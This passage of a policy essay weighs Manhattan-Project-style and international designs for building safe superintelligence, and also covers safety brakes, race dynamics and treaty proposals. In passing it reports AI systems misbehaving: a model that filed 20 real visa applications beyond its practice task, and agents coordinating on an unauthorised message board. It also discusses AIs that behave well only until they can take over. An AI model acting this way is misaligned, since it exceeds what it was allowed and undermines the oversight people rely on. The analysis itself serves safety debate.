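Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, before Groves took over. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in Strasbourg in November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, then left Los Alamos, but almost no one else did the same. The work sped up when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that the danger from Germany had passed, and asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless it refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail. The petition had to go through the army. Groves forwarded it to the War Department on 1 August, and Truman apparently did not see it before Hiroshima.

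The original reason for the project had disappeared, but by then it had momentum, a deadline and another possible use for the bomb. A national AI project started because of a race with China might likewise continue after the race had ended, or after evidence emerged that there had never been much of a race.

### The two tasks compared

| | Manhattan Project | Project for a safe superintelligence |
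|---|---|---|
| Known theory | Physicists could calculate roughly how much material a bomb needed | Nobody can predict what motives a training method will produce |
| Test of success | An explosion | Good behaviour, which an AI may show only until it can win |
| Divisible work | Plants could work separately towards measurable targets | Many experiments can run separately, but somebody has to judge the whole system |
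| Customer | The US Army, which cared more about time than cost | Today, investors and millions of users; in a national project, the government |
| Secrecy | Kept the purpose from most workers, but not from Soviet spies | May slow careless rivals, but hides faults, and a stolen model works at once |
| Rival | Germany, which had stopped trying to build a bomb quickly | Other companies, and perhaps China |
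| Cost of failure | Money, time and perhaps a longer war | Possibly everyone's life |

The physicists trusted their theory of the uranium gun so much that they never tested the complete bomb before Hiroshima. They were less sure of implosion, so they tested it and prepared for the test to fail. They had a 200-ton steel container built to save the plutonium if the chain reaction failed, though they did not use it. Once calculations had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, a failed test would have wasted some plutonium and delayed them by a few weeks or months. Nobody can build a container like that for a superintelligence that can take over.

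The Manhattan Project's many workers were useful because others could check their work. An engineer at Oak Ridge did not need to understand the bomb, since a chemist could measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample. Some safety research can be checked in a similar way. The AI agents that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models could work in parallel because benchmarks measured their results. A larger project could run more such experiments, search for more security holes and build better monitors. But benchmarks can miss the most important danger, and ten thousand more researchers would not fix that unless some of them found a better test.

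Trying several routes at once also works only with a good test. Suppose, for illustration, that each method of building a superintelligence has an independent 30% chance of producing a safe one. With a perfect test, a project that tried ten methods would find at least one safe AI 97% of the time. But suppose the test passes every safe AI and half of the unsafe ones, and the project launches the first AI that passes. With one method, it launches a safe AI 30% of the time, an unsafe one 35% of the time, and otherwise nothing. With ten methods, at least one AI almost always passes, and the project launches a safe AI 46% of the time and an unsafe one 54% of the time.

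The extra routes increase the chance of disaster from 35% to 54%, because they create more chances for an unsafe AI to pass the test. If the test lets through only one unsafe AI in twenty, ten methods lead to a safe launch about 88% of the time. A project that wanted to copy Groves's parallel routes should therefore improve its tests first, and must be willing to launch nothing.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

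The best-known official call for a Manhattan Project for AI came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at most mental work (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The program's goal was to reach AGI first and did not include safety.

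Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had given a fuller argument a few months earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the companies as contractors and a few hundred researchers in a secure building. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and should not control something with so much military power. He also thought a secure lead would help with safety, because the project could use some of that time to work on alignment at the critical moment.

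That last argument is the strongest one for a national project. It requires a real lead and leaders who will give some of it up. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent for giving up a lead, since work sped up once Germany was no longer a rival.

President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 also invoked the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to build a shared platform of computers, data and AI models for scientific research. The mission uses AI to speed up science in general and is not a project to build a superintelligence.

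### American policy in late 2026

By early December 2026, the government had not taken over any AI company. Its main agreement with the industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. That same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The term therefore covers ordinary AI too.

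In the one-page accord, each company promises to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The accord does not create a common government auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

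On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates policy across agencies and must report to Trump within 120 days, around the beginning of February. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will consider whether companies should be legally required to report break-ins and attempts to get round safeguards, and will also look at the effects of too much regulation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the force has no lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

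The force soon had an incident to deal with. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AIs that hack websites, in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

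The accord also now has dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their outside auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have held a first review by their board committees (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, although the law still does not require it to.

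Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government testers inside the companies. A federal office could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months, which is a long time if METR is right about how fast AI research is accelerating.

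Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. California may act sooner. On 18 November its governor published recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

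The bills are closer to the way the government licenses nuclear power stations, with private owners and a regulator who can refuse permission. They do not resemble the Manhattan Project, where the government chose the goal, paid for the work and owned the result.

### Brakes for a national project

If the government did take over, the project would need ways to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea, but proposes seven features that would make it less dangerous:

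1. Technical teams report dangerous abilities to the leadership at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.
2. Anyone on the technical staff can stop a training run. A longer pause needs approval from increasingly senior people.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether to train a new model or give an existing one more access.
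4. Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
5. A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and prepares for crises, including a theft of the model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. A research group develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research sets limits on what AIs may do and reserves some of their work for safety.

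The paper borrows many of its details from other fields. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line. Since 1959 a channel for urgent intelligence has carried warnings to the president, and in its first year it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets staff dispute a technical decision before a panel, ideally of people outside their own chain of command. Szilard could have used such a channel, since his petition had to pass through the general he was trying to stop. So could the OpenAI team that saw agents misbehaving in May 2026, two months before the people leading the security response heard about the message board.

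Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges an obvious weakness in the second feature, which is that a saboteur could keep stopping the project and claim to be worried about safety. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour would limit the damage. The AI might also talk people out of a pause, so the person who carries out the order should have no contact with the model while on duty.

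Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. The board could approve it only by more than a simple majority. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely. A single national project could pause more easily than a company can, because no domestic competitor would overtake it. But the board would still fear being overtaken by a foreign competitor, and might accept a poor safety case as a result.

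### Would it start the race it fears?

Rivals would notice a national project and might respond with their own. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the competition it is trying to win. They add that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. The history of the bomb supports their concern. The United States raced against a German effort that had already slowed, and the American success led Stalin to give the Soviet programme top priority.

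Supporters can reply that holding back won't protect the United States if China speeds up anyway, perhaps in secret. Whether this reply works depends on what each side wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. If they are right, good evidence of what the other is doing could end the race. An agreement to inspect data centres would then do more for American security than a faster project.

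The argument depends on governments believing that they could lose control of a superintelligence. A government that thinks alignment is easy, and that a superintelligence would make it dominant, has little reason to hold back. Evidence about how hard alignment is could therefore help diplomats as much as engineers.

### Sabotage and war

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that nobody could hide a project of this size, and that rivals would treat it as a threat. They expect states to deter one another instead. If one state got close to superintelligence, the others would sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

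In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this would work by default. Every major power would have to believe that superintelligence is close, that its rivals believe so too, and that those rivals would attack. States have seldom taken such risks, and several countries have built nuclear weapons without anyone stopping them. He also asks what a delay of a few months would achieve.

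In February 1943, during the Second World War, Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research, but the plant was running again within months. The Allies then bombed it and sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water. Sabotage held the Germans back, but it took repeated attacks during a war. In peacetime, each attack on a nuclear power would risk starting a war.

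Rendall and colleagues are also unsure that anyone would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which makes a conflict there more dangerous.

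A secret national project would also conflict with deterrence of this kind. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that projects would need to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but not so secure that rival states couldn't see what is going on and interfere. Aschenbrenner wants a project that Chinese spies cannot get into. China could then no longer check how close the project was to superintelligence, and might attack on suspicion alone.

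### Who would hold the power?

Katzke and Futerman's third objection is that a successful project would threaten democracy at home, because whoever commands a superintelligence no longer needs soldiers, officials or voters to cooperate. The Manhattan Project shows how little oversight a secret programme can have. Congress funded it, though only a few members knew what the money was for. As a senator, Harry Truman looked into the spending in 1943 but dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. He did not get a full briefing until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

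One reply is that power over AI is already concentrated in companies whose heads nobody elected. A national project could at least have a board that answers to Congress, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. Congress did move control of the atomic bomb from the army to a civilian commission in 1946, but that was after the war. With a superintelligence, the most important decisions might come before Congress had heard about them.

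Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rated a national project against three alternatives. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or a dictatorship becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt, with the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
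| Private companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter one another by threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour a halt. They admit that a halt would be hard to achieve and is not a complete strategy, so its low scores apply only if countries agree to it and comply. For someone who expects such an agreement to fail, the other three rows are the relevant comparison. In those rows, the national project does better than private companies only on misuse, because it can keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. It does worse on war and lock-in, and no better on loss of control, which is the risk an alignment project would be meant to reduce.

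Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to build an "off switch" before agreeing on whether to use it. The switch would be the legal and technical means to find and stop large AI projects, mainly by controlling specialised chips. Some of that work would suit a Groves-style project, because engineers can divide it up and test whether a chip reports its location or shuts down on command without first solving alignment.

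## Apollo, the Human Genome Project and CERN as models

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its workers. Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the European physics laboratory CERN were also very large, but they worked in public or across borders, and all three reached their goals. ITER, an international fusion reactor in southern France, is the usual cautionary example for such projects because it is running almost twenty years late.

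| Project | Cost | People | Duration | How it coordinated the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | About $25 billion in the money of the time | About 400,000 at the peak | 8 years from the decision to the first landing | NASA managed centrally, and companies built the parts |
| Human Genome Project | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | More than 2,800 researchers | 13 years | 20 centres in six countries divided up the genome and released data daily |
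| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | Between 4 and 5 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator | About 2,500 staff and over 10,000 visiting researchers | 14 years from approval to the first beam | Member states paid for the accelerator, and universities built the detectors |
| ITER | Official estimates above €20 billion | About 1,000 central staff, plus agencies and contractors | Agreement in 2006, research due to start in 2034 | Seven members deliver parts, mostly instead of money |

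### How the work was divided

About nine in ten people on Apollo worked for outside companies and universities. NASA coordinated their work with methods from the Air Force's missile programmes. Engineers wrote down exactly how each part would connect to the parts around it, and a company that wanted to change its part had to convince a board that the rest would still work. An engine maker could then concentrate on the engine's weight, thrust and connections. Developers can't divide an AI model this way, giving its honesty to one contractor and its mathematical ability to another, because training shapes both in the same set of numbers.

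The plan that made the deadline possible owed a lot to the persistence of John Houbolt, an engineer who wanted the main ship to stay in orbit around the Moon while a small craft went down to the surface. After NASA committees dismissed the idea, he bypassed several managers and wrote to one of the agency's top officials in November 1961. NASA adopted the plan the following July. Central management also missed problems. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test, a little over a year after NASA's programme director had sharply criticised the capsule's manufacturer. NASA redesigned the capsule and flew a crew in October 1968.

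The Human Genome Project was even easier to divide, since each centre could take its own stretch of the three billion letters of human DNA. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed in Bermuda to publish longer stretches of sequence within 24 hours, so that no centre could withhold its data. Two years later the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would finish the job in three years for about a tenth of the public budget. Celera could combine the public data with its own, but the public project could not see Celera's data. The project was like Scott Alexander's Dr. Good, who publishes everything while his competitor publishes nothing.

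The consortium responded by rushing out a draft in 2000, with many gaps and errors, and finished the sequence in 2003. Competition sped up the work but lowered the standard of the first version, much as the race models predict. This did little harm because researchers could correct the draft later. Openness also had lasting benefits. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that genes Celera had temporarily kept behind its licences attracted 20–30% less later research and product development. This is an argument for sharing safety techniques, which help most when other developers build on them.

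Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because large accelerators were too expensive for any one of them. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council. CERN's staff run the accelerator, but most physicists who use it work for universities, over which CERN has no authority. They build detectors in collaborations of about 3,000 people, run by elected leaders under written agreements. Two of these, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors to look for the Higgs boson, and both reported it in July 2012. A design fault in one detector would probably not have affected the other. Safety researchers could copy this by having two teams examine the same AI with different methods.

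CERN's founding agreement requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. States could accept these terms easily because their armies didn't need CERN's discoveries in particle physics. They would find the same terms much harder to accept for a project to build a superintelligence.

ITER's members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. They first hoped to start the machine in 2016. Each wanted its own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they split the manufacturing, even of single components. Europe and South Korea, for example, both make sections of the same vacuum vessel. Some sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and cooling pipes had cracked from corrosion. An outside review in 2013 had already blamed weak central management, since the director had little power over the members' agencies.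 The French nuclear regulator and the pandemic caused further delays.

A superintelligence project that handed out work to keep its members happy could run into the same trouble. If others are racing to build a superintelligence, a project that takes twenty extra years will lose. But if nobody else is allowed to build one, slowness is a smaller fault than in fusion, because the project loses the benefits of those years but may gain a safer design.

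### Do small teams have the new ideas?

Houbolt's story fits a common belief that small groups come up with new ideas and large ones develop them. The best-known evidence is a study published in *Nature* in 2019. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The published version covers 65 million, according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*.

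They call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. To calculate the score, they sort later papers into three groups:

- F cite the paper but none of its references
- B cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- R cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The score is (F − B)/(F + B + R). It runs from −1 for work that only develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that completely replaces them. If F is 60 and B and R are 20 each, the score is 40/100, or 0.4.

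As teams grew from one author to fifty, the disruption of their papers fell by 70%. A lone author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and allowed for their topics, so differences between people who work alone and people who work in teams explain only part of it.

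Two of their other results make this pattern harder to apply to AI. Engineering and computing were the only consistent exceptions to it, and researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, which the data left out. Small teams funded by major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large teams, so a government may not get bold ideas just by funding small groups.

A weakness of the score is that citing a popular article can lower it. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a famous article that 900 other papers cite. R rises from 20 to 920, and the score drops from 0.4 to 0.04, although the paper's ideas haven't changed. Large teams tend to cite more references, so their work may look less disruptive than it is.

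*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) found that disruption rises slightly with team size after allowing for changes in citation habits, by only 0.09 standard deviations between 2 and 25 authors. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) replied that the critics had counted citations for only five years, while small teams' work often takes a decade or more to get noticed. With windows of ten years or longer, small teams were again more disruptive.

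Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis in 320 ways. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 of them, and in 58 of the 60 versions they considered most defensible. But the effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5% of a standard deviation, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruptiveness was 30%. On these figures, who is on a team matters much more than its size.

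The argument resumed in October 2026. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) compared each paper with its references one at a time and averaged the results, which removes the penalty for a long reference list. By this measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Huang and Xie also point out that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers.

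Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied within weeks that the new measure classifies almost all important work as disruptive. The old measure rates 107 of 511 Nobel papers as developing earlier work, and 106 of these get a positive (disruptive) score on the new one. One of them reports making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter, from sodium soon after another group had made one from rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the old measure and +0.61 on the new one. They also found that large teams still produce more strongly developing work when the reference lists are equally long.

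The dispute is unresolved, and both sides rely on citation data, which don't measure whether an idea was correct. The evidence is too weak to decide how large a safety project should be.

James Evans, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, advises funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many separate efforts, most of which will fail. That makes sense for research, where a failed idea costs a few salaries, but it would be terrible advice for launching superintelligences.

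### Brooks's rule

Fred Brooks managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and some tasks can't be divided. Everyone also has more people to talk to, because the number of possible pairs rises from 45 in a team of ten to 1,225 in a team of fifty.

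AIs doing research avoid part of this problem, because a new copy of a model starts with everything the original learned in training. But they still have to coordinate, and the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board formed about 720,000 possible pairs. Copies also share blind spots, so a thousand of them may find a flaw in an argument no more reliably than ten.

Brooks's rule applies to projects that are already late. A government that founds a large safety project years before the first critical try has time to train people. If the government waits until a company announces that it is close to superintelligence, doubling the staff may achieve nothing or make things worse.

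### New ideas or more work on old ones?

If safety research lacks a fundamental idea, a project like Apollo is premature. Apollo's engineers could rely on laws of motion that Newton had published almost three centuries earlier. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable, and in particular no test that can distinguish a loyal AI from one that behaves well only until it has a chance to act against people.

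The other answer is that people already know many useful safety measures and don't use them. OpenAI, for example, had not used its existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Better sandboxes, routine monitoring and outside audits need money and competent staff more than genius. Progress on known methods can also lead to new ideas, as when researchers train a model on human ratings and discover how it cheats.

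The second answer is more convincing for AIs that can't take over, because better use of existing methods would have prevented much of the damage in 2026, but the first is more convincing for the first critical try. A project can serve both needs if it works somewhat like CERN, where many independent groups share expensive equipment. The groups would share computing power and access to the insides of the most advanced models, which outside researchers now mostly lack. Small groups with very different theories could then test them on those models.

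### Three designs for an international project

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European institution of roughly this kind. *Building CERN for AI* describes bringing leading researchers together, giving them freedom and excellent equipment, and asking them to build AI that people can trust. Its companion report, *CERN for AI*, argues that the investment needed is too large for any single European government or company. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI. The Centre says the Commission's planned research body, RAISE, could become one part of it. But a commentary in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, complains that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the original CERN.

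A European CERN for AI would have member states and would own what it built. It would have no power to stop OpenAI or a Chinese company, so it would have to compete with them or concentrate on safety methods that they might adopt. In one of the race models, adding a cautious public project can still reduce the risk. But if the institution's main purpose is to make Europe competitive, as some of its supporters want, it could become another hurried competitor.

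*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive design. Member states would ban all development of advanced AI outside a single joint institution, while narrow AI tools would stay legal. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the consortium would work in closed buildings on an isolated network, and that a worldwide limit on computing power would keep others from overtaking it. This would give researchers the time that racing companies lack. All member states would share the benefits.

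MAGIC handles competition best, but its plan for dealing with cheating is the least developed. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover the ban's political feasibility or the rules needed to enforce it. Countries that don't sign wouldn't be bound by the ban, and if the consortium overlooks a problem, there would be no other legal project that might notice it. Two teams inside the consortium could partly make up for this by checking each other's work, as ATLAS and CMS do at CERN.

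The third model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed a quick interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60% at first. Important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. Intelsat covered every inhabited region within five years and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade.

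Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns this into a plan. The project would build AGI, defined as an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and then go on to superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important for making chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

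Several safeguards would keep the Americans from taking the AI for themselves. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government could switch any of them off. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. Countries outside the project that stopped training advanced models would get cheap access and a share of the profits, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

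This is the most concrete of the three designs, so its difficulties are easier to see. Splitting the model protects the stored copy, but with ordinary methods the computers that run it need the whole model, so a government that seized a working data centre might still get it if the switch failed. China may join but would not be a founder, and it might prefer to build its own system. The project would also pay for training runs three or ten times as large as those the companies would otherwise attempt. This would give it a bigger lead and more freedom to pause, but it would also bring the first critical try closer.

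Intelsat's monopoly didn't last. Regional systems and undersea cables took away its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. A second superintelligence project, unlike a second satellite network, could put people in danger, so it would have to be safe too.

| | Who joins | Who holds the AI | What stops defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | European states | The institution | Nothing, since others remain free to build |
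| MAGIC | All states willing to sign | The consortium alone | A ban and a limit on computing power, with enforcement left open |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding democracies, then others | The founders jointly, with an American majority of votes | Split models, off switches and exclusion from AI trade |

### Slowing down together

These plans have not been carried out, but companies and governments have tried looser kinds of coordination. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

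Only the second step would directly slow development. It is also much harder, because a company that slows down alone achieves little, as Gan's model illustrates. And competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

Any such agreement would depend partly on employees, since a company can't run a large secret training project unless its engineers keep quiet. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. They wanted companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism and to create a way for employees to reach regulators and independent experts anonymously. A promise to slow down would be easier to trust if companies did both.

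In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

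When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said he would not allow "globalist" regulation of it, as reported in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. They did agree that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

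This promise matters for the first critical try because an AI needs less ability to overpower humanity if governments have already given it their weapons. But Bessent described no way for either side to check that the other is keeping the promise, and the promise doesn't limit how capable an AI anyone may build. He also said that American companies have to keep their lead. In the week of the summit, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

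### Agreeing not to build it

A more drastic proposal is for everyone to agree not to build a superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. People who disagree about whether superintelligence can be made safe can support the same statement, although those who think it can't would expect the ban to be permanent.

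The Machine Intelligence Research Institute followed in November 2025 with a draft treaty for how a ban might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate it took to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. Members would also ban research that could make these limits useless.

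The ban on research is necessary because better algorithms need less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, then after four years a training run at the computing limit can achieve what would have taken 81 times as much computing power at the start. But banning research is far more intrusive than counting chips. Inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use, but they can't see which mathematicians have found a better algorithm. The draft argues that its plan would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, but concedes that the political will doesn't exist yet.

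A treaty like this has a better chance while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, because inspectors can then track the chips from the factory. That may change if China succeeds in building its own chip industry. Bessent says this effort is why Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, though he thinks China's industry is probably many years behind.
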